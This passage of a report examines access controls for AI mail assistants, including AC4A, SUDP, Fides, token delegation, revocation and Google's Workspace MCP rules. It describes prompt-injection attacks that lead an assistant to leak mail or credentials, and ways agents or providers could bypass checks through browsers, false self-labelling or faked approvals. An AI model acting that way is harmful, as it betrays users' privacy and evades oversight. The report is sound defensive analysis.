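The application's developer supplies a function that uses each call's name and the values in it to determine which permissions the call needs. For example, a request for events from 1 to 31 January 2024 needs read access to that month. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains.

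Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. After the user granted read access to June 2026, AC4A blocked a request for July. It also blocked an attempt to add an event on 29 June, which required permission to create events. When the agent used a browser, AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent saw it. A mail service could similarly organise its data as threads inside a mailbox, so Maya could grant permission to read and answer one thread.

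These case studies show that the method can work in real applications, but not how often it stops attacks or how many tasks agents complete under it. Its main drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the link between operations and data. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook's web page without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it, and the agent can still see any part of the page that the link leaves out.

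An error in this link can also go unnoticed. If the function reports that a call reads January when the call really reads until mid-February, AC4A will allow the call with permission for January alone. Even a correct permission can cover too much. Permission to change one event on a certain day also allows the assistant to delete another event on that day, and the permission lasts until the user removes it.

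### Keeping the credential away from the assistant

An assistant that holds Maya's access token may be able to avoid these checks by calling Gmail directly. A planted instruction could also make it reveal the token to someone else. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the credential to a separate program, called a custodian, which carries out only operations the user has authorised. The custodian could run on Maya's computer or on a company's server.

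For her reply to the plumber, SUDP would work like this:

1. The assistant proposes the exact reply, with a placeholder instead of the credential.
2. The custodian adds a random number that it will accept only once, and sends the proposal to Maya's device.
3. The device shows her the reply. She approves it with a passkey, a cryptographic key that she might unlock with a fingerprint. The passkey signs H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where o is the operation, r is the random number, the label marks the signature's purpose and H is a hash function.
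4. The same use of the passkey produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt her Google credential.
5. The custodian recomputes the hash, checks the signature, decrypts the credential and sends the reply. The assistant receives only the result.

If anyone changes the recipient or the text after Maya approves the reply, the hash no longer matches and the custodian does not send it. A thief who copies the custodian's stored files gets only an encrypted credential, whereas the thieves in the Drift case got usable tokens. An attacker who takes over the custodian while it is running can still read the credential, unless the hardware protects the custodian's memory.

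Maya could also sign a standing grant for routine operations, such as reading her inbox for a weekly summary. The custodian would then repeat the operation without asking her until the grant expired. The assistant would regain standing access, but only for the operations she signed, and it would still never hold the credential.

Yu and colleagues prove SUDP's main security properties mathematically, under standard assumptions about cryptography. In their speed test, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test left out the time Maya would spend reading and approving the reply, which would far exceed that difference. The researchers haven't yet measured how much work the approvals would create in everyday use. SUDP carries out whatever Maya signs, so if she approves a harmful message, the custodian will send it.

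### Tracking where the data came from

A rule that lets Maya's assistant send messages only to the plumber's address does not stop it from pasting a bank letter into the reply. To catch this, an automatic check needs a record of where the text came from. Information-flow control provides that record by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as software copies or combines the data.

CaMeL, a research system from 2025, separates planning a task from reading untrusted text. For Maya's errand, one model would receive her request, but not her mail, and write a short program to find the invoice and answer it. A second model, with no tools, would read the emails and extract details such as the sender's address. An interpreter would then run the program, track which values came from which email, and check its policies before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an email could corrupt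 one of the extracted details, but it could not add a forwarding step to the program. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes to an agent's internal design and reduces how well the agent completes tasks.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a system from Microsoft researchers that lets the model choose its next step as results arrive. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether it comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources, so a summary that draws on one untrusted email is untrusted, and only people who may read all of the sources may read the summary.

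When a tool returns an untrusted email, Fides stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. If the model needs information from the text, it can query a separate model that has no tools. Fides can restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a planted instruction.

Ordinary software can apply two policies before each tool call. One allows an action with consequences only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. The other allows data to go only to people on that data's list of permitted readers. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, so the readers of a letter the bank emailed to Maya would be Maya and the bank. Fides would block sending the letter's text to the plumber or a stranger.

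The policy on readers, if applied strictly, would also stop Maya from sending the plumber's invoice to her landlord, who was not on the original email. A provider could make an exception when untrusted text did not affect the decision to send, because Maya probably wanted the invoice sent. The exception would make the assistant more useful, but the provider would then rely on the integrity labels alone to keep the bank letter private.

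Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after the researchers corrected cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly, and the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
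| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files, are closest to Maya's. With its checks on, Fides completed 59% of them, compared with 75% for an unprotected agent. Adding the checks to an ordinary agent reduced completion much more, because once the agent had read an untrusted email, it could take few further actions. Hiding the email in a variable avoids much of this loss.

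Part of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably do better. Other tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and Fides blocks payments that result from untrusted text.

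No attack succeeded, which is impressive, but the result depends partly on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real provider can't know in advance where attacks will appear, so it would have to mark more of the mailbox as untrusted, and its assistant would probably complete fewer tasks. Fides also doesn't prevent a hostile email from spoiling a summary, or an observer from learning something from the order in which the assistant calls its tools.

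### Disclosures that return in a later task

Labels can also get lost when data leaves the assistant and comes back. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to check in for a flight, which involves giving the airline a passport number. In a separate request, the traveller asks it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, but the number may no longer be labelled because the confirmation arrives as a new document from the airline.

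*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), which gives this example, proposes a system called GAAP that keeps a log of disclosures. The log records that the airline received the passport number, so GAAP can take account of this when the airline sends data back. Without the log, GAAP could ask for permission to share the confirmation, but the traveller would have to realise what it might contain.

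The same thing could happen to Maya if her assistant gave the plumber the code to her front gate and later forwarded his booking confirmation to a neighbour. A check limited to the second task would treat the confirmation as an ordinary email from a tradesman. The log would help, but it could lead to unnecessary questions if GAAP treated every later message from the plumber as possibly containing the code. The log would also become a sensitive record of what Maya had shared and with whom.

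### Limits lost between the policy and the credential

Even a correct policy can fail if only part of it reaches the service that carries out the action. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending any mail, so the assistant could also email Bob.

Zhou and Zhang state the requirement that this system breaks as a preservation condition:

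α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects that those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example from a web request into "a reply to the plumber". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows. The condition requires the policy to allow every effect that the implementation allows. An implementation may block more than the policy does, which makes the assistant less useful but doesn't exceed the user's permission.

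Maya's assistant has the same problem with Gmail's scopes. A Progent rule or an SUDP custodian could add the missing limit on recipients, but only if every request to Gmail passed through it. A rule that covered only the mail tool would not apply if the assistant opened Gmail in a browser, as ChatGPT's agent mode did in Michael and Roesner's tests.

A program that checks each call separately can also fail to enforce a limit on quantity. Suppose Maya allows one reply, the connection fails before Gmail confirms it, and the assistant tries again. Each attempt satisfies the rule, but the plumber may receive two messages. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving both attempts the same identifier, so a service that can detect duplicates ignores the second. This works less well with an assistant than with ordinary software, because the assistant may reword the reply or switch tools after a failure, making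 the second attempt look like a new operation.

To test the preservation condition, someone also has to know what each tool can do. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool may read, where it may send that data and what it may change. If a mail tool began passing messages to an outside company, its contract would have to change, even if the tool's name and inputs stayed the same. Like AC4A's permission functions, these contracts would need constant maintenance.

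### Choosing where to check

The table compares the four places where a check could run during Maya's errand.

| Place | What the check can limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call (Progent, AC4A) | The thread, the recipient and, with suitable rules, the wording | Text in the assistant's answers, and tools that bypass the checker |
| Credential holder (SUDP) | The exact operation that Maya signed | A harmful operation that she approves |
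| Data flow (CaMeL, Fides, GAAP) | Where text from a particular email can go | Data with the wrong label, and hints that the assistant's behaviour gives away |
| Gmail's own interface | The operations covered by her scopes, whichever route a request takes | Misuse within those scopes |

These checks have different drawbacks. Progent can run as a separate program in front of an existing agent without changes to the agent, but then it can't check calls to the agent's built-in tools. Fides needs labels for the data and a policy for each tool, and its queries to the separate model add delay and computation. SUDP adds almost no delay of its own but requires Maya to approve each new kind of operation.

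Using all three safeguards together would protect Maya better than any one alone. A custodian could keep the credential away from the assistant, a rule could fix the recipient, and labels could keep the bank letter out of the reply. But if the assistant's provider ran all three, she would have to trust that every request passed through them. She could rely less on the provider if the custodian ran on her own computer and the provider held no other credential for her account. Google's check doesn't depend on the provider, but it can't be more precise than the scopes.

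## Recording who acts for whom, and ending a grant

A request to Gmail for the plumber's thread might come from Maya, her assistant, or a second agent that the assistant has asked to do the search. Google must be able to tell them apart to limit or cut off one without affecting the others.

### Impersonation and delegation

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, whoever receives a program's requests cannot tell the program from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the recipient can see that it is acting for the user.

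An assistant that opens Gmail in a browser where Maya has signed in is close to impersonating her. An ordinary OAuth connection falls in between. Google knows which company's registered app holds the token, but not which of that company's agents is using it. Many businesses identify their agents even less clearly. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities. The rest ran them on shared keys or people's credentials.

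Separate identities let a host apply different rules to a user and her assistant. Google could allow Maya to delete mail but refuse the same request from her assistant, even though both are using her account. Separate identities also help anyone who later has to find out whether Maya or her assistant sent a message.

In token exchange, a program sends the authorization server one token for the person it represents and another that identifies the program itself. The server checks both and can return a new token that names both parties. The program can also ask for a narrower scope. If Maya's assistant passed the search to a separate agent, the new token might contain this:

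```json
{
  "iss": "https://accounts.host.example",
  "aud": "https://mail.host.example",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "exp": 1796385600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://search-agent.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" }
  }
}
```

The addresses and the scope are invented, but the field names are standard. The first `sub` (subject) identifies Maya. The outer `act` (actor) identifies the search agent, which is making the request, and the inner one identifies the assistant that passed the work to it. The token expires at noon UTC on 4 December 2026.

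The authorization server decides whether to issue such a token. The standard also treats earlier actors as information only, so Google would have to base its decision on Maya, the scope and the search agent, and could not refuse the request on the grounds that it distrusted the assistant named in the token.

### A credential for the agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want any service an agent contacts to be able to verify that it is an AI agent, whom it represents and what that person has allowed. They propose three credentials:

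- The user's ID token comes from the company that signs her in, as it does today.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and can set out the agent's limits, when they expire and where to check for revocation.

The delegation token refers to one agent, so a thief could not simply attach it to another. The description of the agent can also prevent honest mistakes. In one of the researchers' examples, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal gives the agent a patient's records, including a video the agent cannot interpret, and the doctor relies on the agent's incomplete diagnosis. If the portal had received a description of this limitation, it could have requested that a person review the video.

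South and colleagues propose letting users write an agent's limits in ordinary language. For example, a user might allow an agent to work in the directories about "projectAlpha" but not in the financial folders. A language model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden directories, the user corrects it, and ordinary software enforces it. They prefer to limit resources, such as files, rather than tasks, because software can list files but cannot easily list everything that counts as "drafting a report".

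Maya might write, "Answer tradespeople, but stay out of anything from my bank." The model would have to turn "my bank" into a list of addresses, and she would have to notice if it left out the mortgage department. If she changed banks, the old list would not cover letters from the new one. South and colleagues acknowledge that instructions can be mistranslated or go out of date, and they leave testing the translation to future work. Their scheme also lets the sign-in company track which services an agent visits.

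### The standards so far

In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, published a longer assessment, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). Tobin South was its lead editor and the first author of the earlier proposal, so the two are not independent endorsements of delegation. The assessment finds that OAuth works well for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation while the user is present, but less well when agents work across organisations, run unattended for days or pass work to each other.

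For unattended work, the paper recommends an existing standard, CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication). An agent that needs permission sends a request to the user's phone and can carry on with other work while it waits. Otsuka and colleagues object that people could not answer such requests as fast as autonomous agents would generate them. Their objection is fair if agents ask about every step, but less so if they ask only about the occasional payment or unusual recipient.

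Several proposals have gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed that the consent request identify the specific agent, which would then have to prove its identity before receiving a token. Their draft expired in February 2026 without a working group adopting it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is less ambitious and has had more success. It applies existing standards to agents and identifies gaps. Employees of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and the sign-in company Okta helped write it, so the work has some industry support. An IETF working group adopted the draft and had replaced it with its own version by September. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the document, which is still a draft.

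Even the `act` field needs more work. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards provide no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token. A July draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, tries to combine several OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. Until companies agree on such details, another company's server might not correctly interpret a Google token that names Maya and her assistant.

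### Passing work to other agents

When an assistant passes work to another agent, the second agent should receive no more authority than the first one has. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) expresses this as a set of conditions, including:

Perm(child) ⊆ Perm(parent) and t_end(child) ≤ t_end(parent)

The second agent's permissions must be a subset of the first agent's and must end no later. To check that they are a subset, software needs a definition of what each permission covers. For example, permission to "read customer case 123" is narrower than permission to "read all support records", but a program can't determine that from the wording alone.

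With token exchange, the assistant asks the authorization server for a narrower token each time it passes on work. This keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder add limits without contacting the server. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a code. For Maya's search, the codes might be:

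```text
s0 = HMAC(k,  "grant 731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "sender = office@plumber.example")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "until 12:00 UTC on 4 December 2026")
```

The host keeps the key k and gives the assistant s0. The assistant adds the three limits and passes them to the search agent with s3, but keeps the earlier codes to itself. The search agent can add a fourth limit in the same way. It cannot remove the time limit, because that would require s2, which it cannot work out from s3. When the token comes back, the host recalculates the codes from k and checks that the last one matches.

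Anyone who checks a macaroon needs the secret key and could therefore forge one. This matters little if Google checks its own tokens, but is a problem when several companies have to check them. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) avoids this problem with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the signer can produce. Each agent adds a signed block that names the next agent, narrows the limits and describes the purpose. Verification fails if a block widens the limits. In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks and added 2.35 milliseconds of delay in a working system with several agents.

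These tokens limit each agent, but not necessarily the total. Suppose Maya lets her assistant email up to ten plumbers for quotes, and it splits the work between two agents. If each gets a token allowing ten emails and sends six, neither exceeds its limit, but together they send twelve. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that AIP's spending limits have this weakness, because each is a ceiling for one token and not a running balance.

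The assistant could give each agent five emails instead. This works until something fails, as Zhu and Wang show with a user who has authorised two payments:

1. A coordinator gives agents A and B one payment each.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A requests its payment, but the reply gets lost.
4. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives its unused payment to B.
5. B makes a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through.

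The user authorised two payments and the agents have made three. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang propose to keep counting A's payment against the total until the payment service confirms what happened. They prove that this preserves the limit, provided every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules, and they tested it with simulated crashes and lost messages. A payment whose outcome nobody can establish may permanently use up part of the allowance, though this seems a minor drawback when the allowance is for emails to plumbers.

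Agents that might lose contact with each other have to divide a shared allowance beforehand, because otherwise each could use the same last unit. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding software tracks cumulative limits, including the number of irreversible actions, so that no agent keeps its own count.

### Why grants last, and what ends them

OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was away. In an example from South and colleagues, a calendar service reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The service would be of little use if the traveller had to be present each time. Assistants that run scheduled tasks also need access while the user is away. Providers probably also have a commercial reason to avoid asking again, since some users would not bother to reconnect.

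Developer documentation from Google and Microsoft describes several ways for the refresh token, and with it the standing access, to end.

| What ends access | How it works | When it fails to help |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Microsoft's refresh tokens typically last 90 days, but each use brings a new one | An assistant in regular use can keep renewing its access |
| Disuse | Google cancels a refresh token that nobody has used for six months | A scheduled task counts as use, even if the account holder no longer reads the results |
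| A changed password | Google cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes | A grant that covers only Drive or Calendar can survive |
| Revocation | The account holder disconnects the assistant | She has to remember that she connected it |

Maya could cut off the assistant's access to Gmail by changing her password, though she would probably be doing it for some other reason.

Revoking access stops future access but does not undo what the assistant has already done. The plumber still has the reply, and the provider may still hold copies of her emails. A Drive file that the assistant shared with a stranger stays shared, and a Gmail filter it created keeps sorting her mail. After a suspected attack, she should therefore disconnect the assistant and also check her sharing settings and filters.

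Requests already under way may also finish. If Google has accepted a message for sending, cancelling the token will not recall the message. An access token can keep working after the grant ends if the server checks only the token's signature and expiry time, not whether someone has revoked it. The one-hour token in the OAuth draft's example could then allow up to an hour of further access.

### Revocation in a chain

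Ending access is harder when the assistant has passed work to another agent. Token exchange does not link the new token to the old one, so cancelling the assistant's token may leave the search agent's token working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running unnoticed. South calls revocation in such systems a "largely unsolved" problem.

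One difficulty in ending a grant is deciding who should lose access. Suppose Maya has authorised both her assistant and a travel planner to use the same calendar agent. If she withdraws only the assistant's permission, the agent should still be able to work for the travel planner.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent these relationships as a graph G, in which each arrow, or edge, is one delegation. When someone withdraws an edge e, the agents that should lose authority are:

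T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by a chain of valid delegations. The formula gives the agents that had such a chain before the withdrawal but not after it. In Maya's case no agent loses access, because the chain through the travel planner is still valid. If the assistant had been the only route, the calendar agent and the booking agent would both have lost access.

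Liu and colleagues compared VERA's rule with two simpler ones in 1,960 simulated withdrawals, using workflows they ran in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Cutting off the agent and everything below it gave the right result in 35.7% of cases. It often failed because it stopped agents that still had another valid authorisation. Following the chain only within one company was right in 49.0% of cases. In all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another company, this method left some agents with access they should have lost. VERA's rule was necessarily right every time, because the researchers used it to define the right result.

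If Maya cuts off both the assistant and the travel planner at once, software that checks each withdrawal separately will leave the calendar agent connected, because each check still counts the route that the other withdrawal removes. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

VERA lets an agent keep its access as long as one route of authorisation remains. That suits someone tidying up old connections, but after an attack Maya might want the calendar agent to stop completely, whoever else had authorised it. She would need a separate option for that, with a label that makes the difference clear.

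VERA also does not specify how each company learns of a revocation. South points to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard that lets companies notify each other of security events almost immediately. An agent may keep working until the notice arrives. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the number of operations it could perform after a revocation as v(TTL + δ), where v is the number of operations per second, TTL is how long the receiving service relies on its existing information, and δ is the delay in delivering the revocation. An agent that opened one email a second could read 3,660 emails if TTL were an hour and δ a minute.

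South recommends limiting how many operations a token allows as well as how long it lasts. A token that allowed 20 reads would expose at most 20 emails, however late the host learned that the grant had ended, provided that the host kept a single count across all copies of the token.

### Consent with an end date

Open banking offers a precedent for access that ends unless the customer renews it. In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gives people rights over their financial data. The rule lets an outside app collect a customer's bank data for at most one year after her latest authorisation. If she doesn't renew, the app must stop collecting data. It must also stop using or keeping the data it has collected, unless it still reasonably needs that data to provide the service she requested.

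The rule's legal position is weak. Banks challenged it in court, and in 2025 the bureau decided to reconsider it. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the reconsideration was finished. The one-year limit is therefore more useful here as a model than as evidence of what works in practice.

Europe has more experience with renewal. Under EU payment rules, a customer who uses an app to view her bank accounts must periodically prove her identity to each bank again. The interval was originally 90 days, and in 2023 the EU extended it to 180 because frequent checks were discouraging people from using the apps. The United Kingdom kept the 90-day interval, but since 2022 the app has been able to ask the customer to reconfirm her consent, so she no longer has to sign in again at every bank.

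Signing in again proves that the customer is who she claims to be, but it doesn't necessarily make her consider whether she still wants the app. Reconfirming consent raises that question directly, though the company asking it benefits if she says yes.

For mail assistants, the main objection to renewal is that it adds to approval fatigue. It could also get people used to signing in through links in messages, which would make their passwords easier to steal. But renewals would be rare compared with requests to approve individual actions. Someone with ten connected services would see ten prompts a year under a one-year limit and about twenty under a 180-day limit. Monthly renewal would mean 120, which seems hard to justify for services that only read a calendar.

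Renewal also has an advantage over approval prompts, because it protects people who ignore it. Someone who has forgotten an assistant will probably not respond to its renewal request, and its access will end. Someone who uses the assistant every day may click "renew" without much thought, but at least knows it is there.

A reasonable compromise would be for permission to read to expire after a year and permission to send to expire sooner, perhaps after 90 days, since a misled assistant can do more harm if it can send. Only Maya's own activity should extend either period, so that a weekly summary she has forgotten about could not renew its own access. The provider would have to warn her before a scheduled task stopped, because she might be relying on it to remind her about the plumber's bill.

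## The account host's power to set and enforce limits

An end date on Maya's permission would protect her only if someone enforced it. Google is well placed to do that because it issues the tokens and answers every request for her mail. It can refuse a request even if Maya has allowed it and her assistant's provider wants to make it. It can also apply the same limit to every assistant at once.

### Deciding which apps may ask

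Google exercises much of its control before the user sees a consent screen. SecureAuth's *Google Workspace* notes that Google doesn't let software register itself, so each provider has to register its app with Google in advance. Google then reviews apps that request sensitive data, a process called verification. Until an app passes, Google warns users that it is unverified and limits how many people can connect it.

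Google gives its strictest review to apps that request restricted scopes. These include any Gmail scope that lets an app read, create or change messages, and any Drive scope that reaches files the user has not picked individually. The `drive.file` scope is not restricted, so developers who need only chosen files can avoid the extra review by requesting less access. Gmail has no scope limited to a single thread, so developers who need only one thread cannot do the same.

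An app with a restricted scope must go through the Cloud Application Security Assessment, a standard set of security checks. Google may also require periodic assessments by an outside company it designates, depending on the service and the number of users. Developers must encrypt stored tokens, report security incidents promptly and protect against prompt injection. Encryption might have made the Drift tokens harder to steal, unless the thieves had also gained access to the keys.

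Besides banning the use of Workspace data to train general AI models, Google's policy bars developers from selling the data or using it for advertising or to assess someone for a loan. They may use it only for features that are "visible and prominent" in the app. Some products, including mobile keyboards and tools for exporting mail once, may not use Gmail scopes at all. But reviewing an app does not reveal how it will handle each request, and a provider that passes every check could still open 200 emails to find one invoice.

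Microsoft gives much of this power to the customer's administrator. In a work or school account, the administrator can stop employees from connecting apps, let them connect only apps from verified publishers with low-risk permissions, or leave the choice to them. An employee who is blocked can ask the administrator to approve the app. Some permissions always need an administrator's approval, including those that let a program read mailboxes across an organisation with no user signed in. In 2025, Microsoft tightened the default policy it manages to require an administrator's approval before an outside app can access employees' files and sites.

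An administrator may know more about an app than the employee who wants it, and can refuse it for everyone. But a single approval for the whole staff can also give an app more access than it needs to everyone's accounts. Google also lets administrators block or allow apps. A personal account like Maya's has no administrator, so only Google's own defaults can do this.

### Google's rule for AI agents

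Until now, assistants have reached Gmail through the REST API, the same programming interface other software uses. In May 2026, Google opened a preview of its own MCP servers for Workspace. Google's *New: Agent tools and security updates* (2026) cited misuse of the interfaces and "unintended large-scale data egress" (data leaving in bulk) as reasons for managing agents differently.

Google made the servers generally available on 24 November. They cover Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. According to Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), they come with a command-line tool for agents that run in a terminal and a new developer contract, the Workspace AI Tools Addendum.

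The addendum makes the previously optional servers mandatory for AI agents. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, quotes its rule that a tool must use them if it "is or is driven by an AI Agent". The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027, 69 days after the announcement. Faisal (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail*, reports that agents may use the command-line tool instead. The rule does not affect people who open Gmail themselves or ordinary software such as a nightly backup.

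For Maya's errand, the new route would work roughly like this:

1. Her assistant's provider registers with Google and ticks a box marked "Use this client for an AI-powered agent".
2. Maya signs in and grants scopes, as she does today.
3. The assistant picks a search tool from Google's list. Google checks the request against its policies before returning anything.
4. The assistant picks the reply tool, and the server requires a confirmation from Maya before it sends the message.
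5. Google records the calls in a log.

The scopes stay as broad as before, but Google can now also set limits through the tools it offers. It decides which tools exist, which values they accept and which calls need confirmation. For example, it could offer a tool that replies within a thread but not one that writes to a new address, although `gmail.send` permits both.

The tick box also helps Google tell Maya's actions from her assistant's, since Google can recognise a token that belongs to an agent. But providers classify themselves, so a dishonest one could leave the box empty without Google noticing. The addendum forbids providers to disguise an agent, and Google can restrict a tool or suspend an account that breaks the rule.

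Even an honestly labeled agent can still make some use of the old route, calling the REST API directly. *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (gabrielanhaia, 2026) quotes Google's statement that "technical enforcement begins" on February 1. According to Smith, agents that call the REST API directly will then be held to the lowest usage quota, whatever their developers pay. An agent with few users might work under that quota for a long time while breaching its contract.

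An assistant can also avoid both interfaces by operating a browser in which the user has signed in, as ChatGPT's agent mode did in Michael and Roesner's tests. This may look to Google like Maya reading her own mail. Google can therefore best enforce its limits against companies that register openly and want to keep doing business with it, which probably include the makers of most assistants people use.

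### How much the confirmations protect

Parekh (2026), in *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents*, reports that Google's servers require confirmation before an agent sends email, changes who can open a Drive file or makes bulk edits. This requirement would be harder to avoid than a confirmation the AI provider chooses to offer. Claude's Auto mode, for instance, can send an email without asking, but Google's server could hold the message until the user agreed, whatever setting they had chosen in Claude.

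How well this works depends on who shows Maya the question. Google's developer documentation explains how to handle approvals through "form elicitation". With this method, an MCP server sends a form to the assistant's software, which displays it and returns the user's answer. The server can't verify that a person answered. A careless or dishonest provider could return "accept" without asking Maya, and Google would send the message. Google could get better evidence by showing the question on its own page, or by requiring a signature from Maya's device, as SUDP does.

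Even when an approval really comes from the user, it can be a mistake. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that "overly trusting users" may approve destructive actions without checking them, and Yan's results suggest that many would. Still, Google's choice of which actions need confirmation seems sensible. Sending, sharing and bulk changes are hard to undo, and reading is not on the list, so Maya would not have to approve every search. But this also means that confirmations do not limit what the assistant reads.

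None of Gmail's scopes can stop outside assistants from reading particular messages, but planned controls could. Faisal reports that Google intends to add time-limited approvals and a way for administrators and users to block outside agents from particular Gmail messages and Drive files. If Google builds this for personal accounts, Maya could keep her bank letters away from every outside assistant, so a planted instruction could not make one reveal them.

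A block list is still weaker protection than least privilege. It leaves everything open except what someone has thought to block, so Maya would have to remember to block the clinic and her sister as well as the bank. The list would help a great deal if she could block by sender, but much less if she had to mark each message.

Google also requires developers to screen prompts and responses for injected instructions. In its security guide for the preview, Google let them use its Model Armor service or a documented alternative. Model Armor can block material that matches its filters, but a developer who turns on its logging stores the full text that passes through it, which can create another copy of Maya's mail. Google warns that this logging might expose sensitive information.

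### What the addendum allows providers to keep

The addendum's data rules go further than Google's older policy. The table follows Smith's account of them.

| Subject | Rule for the provider | Likely effect on Maya's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Active tasks | It may process Workspace data only for "active, user-authorized tasks" | It may find the invoice, but has a weaker excuse for studying her mailbox in case that proves useful |
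| Deletion | It must delete the data when the user disconnects | Disconnecting Gmail should also remove copies, which OAuth revocation does not do |
| Retention | Google can impose a 30-day limit on indexes, profiles and similar material built from the data | It might have to rebuild its memory of her correspondents every month, or do without one |
| Training | It may not use the data to train, fine-tune, evaluate or distil models | Her plumber's invoice should not end up in a model |

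These rules do nearly what data-protection law tries to do through purpose limitation and minimisation. They apply wherever the provider does business with Google, and nobody has to prove in court that a purpose was too broad. They might even help the plumber, who has no contract with anyone involved.

Much will depend on what counts as an "active" task. Maya authorised a weekly summary when she scheduled it, but it is less clear whether that task is still active months after she stops reading the summaries. A strict reading would require the provider to check, while a loose one would let any standing instruction justify ongoing access.

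The addendum is also a contract between Google and the provider, so Maya and the plumber may have no right to enforce it. Google cannot see from its own servers whether the provider has deleted anything. It can threaten to cut off access, which is a serious penalty for a mail assistant, but it first has to learn of the breach.

Google's own assistant follows looser rules on training and deletion, as described earlier. Google changed its privacy policy on advertising in October and now promises not to personalise ads with Gmail, Drive or Photos content unless the user makes that data available to other Google services that support such ads. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, reads this exception as covering content that people share with Gemini. Outside developers may not use the same data for advertising at all.

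### Lost functions and favoured partners

The managed servers began with fewer functions than the interface they replace. On 26 November, Smith reported that Gmail's server could search mail, read threads, create drafts and apply labels, but that sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts required "partner access". Anthropic already advertised sending and forwarding as functions of its connector. An independent developer's assistant could only create a draft for Maya, even if she had given it permission to send.

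*Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported on 27 November that Gmail's server had added tools for sending, replying, forwarding and four other mailbox operations, so the report of 26 November is out of date on what the server can do. If the new tools are open to every developer, the most damaging example of favouritism ended three days after the launch. According to Parekh, Google has also said that it is working to close the remaining gap between the servers and the older interface.

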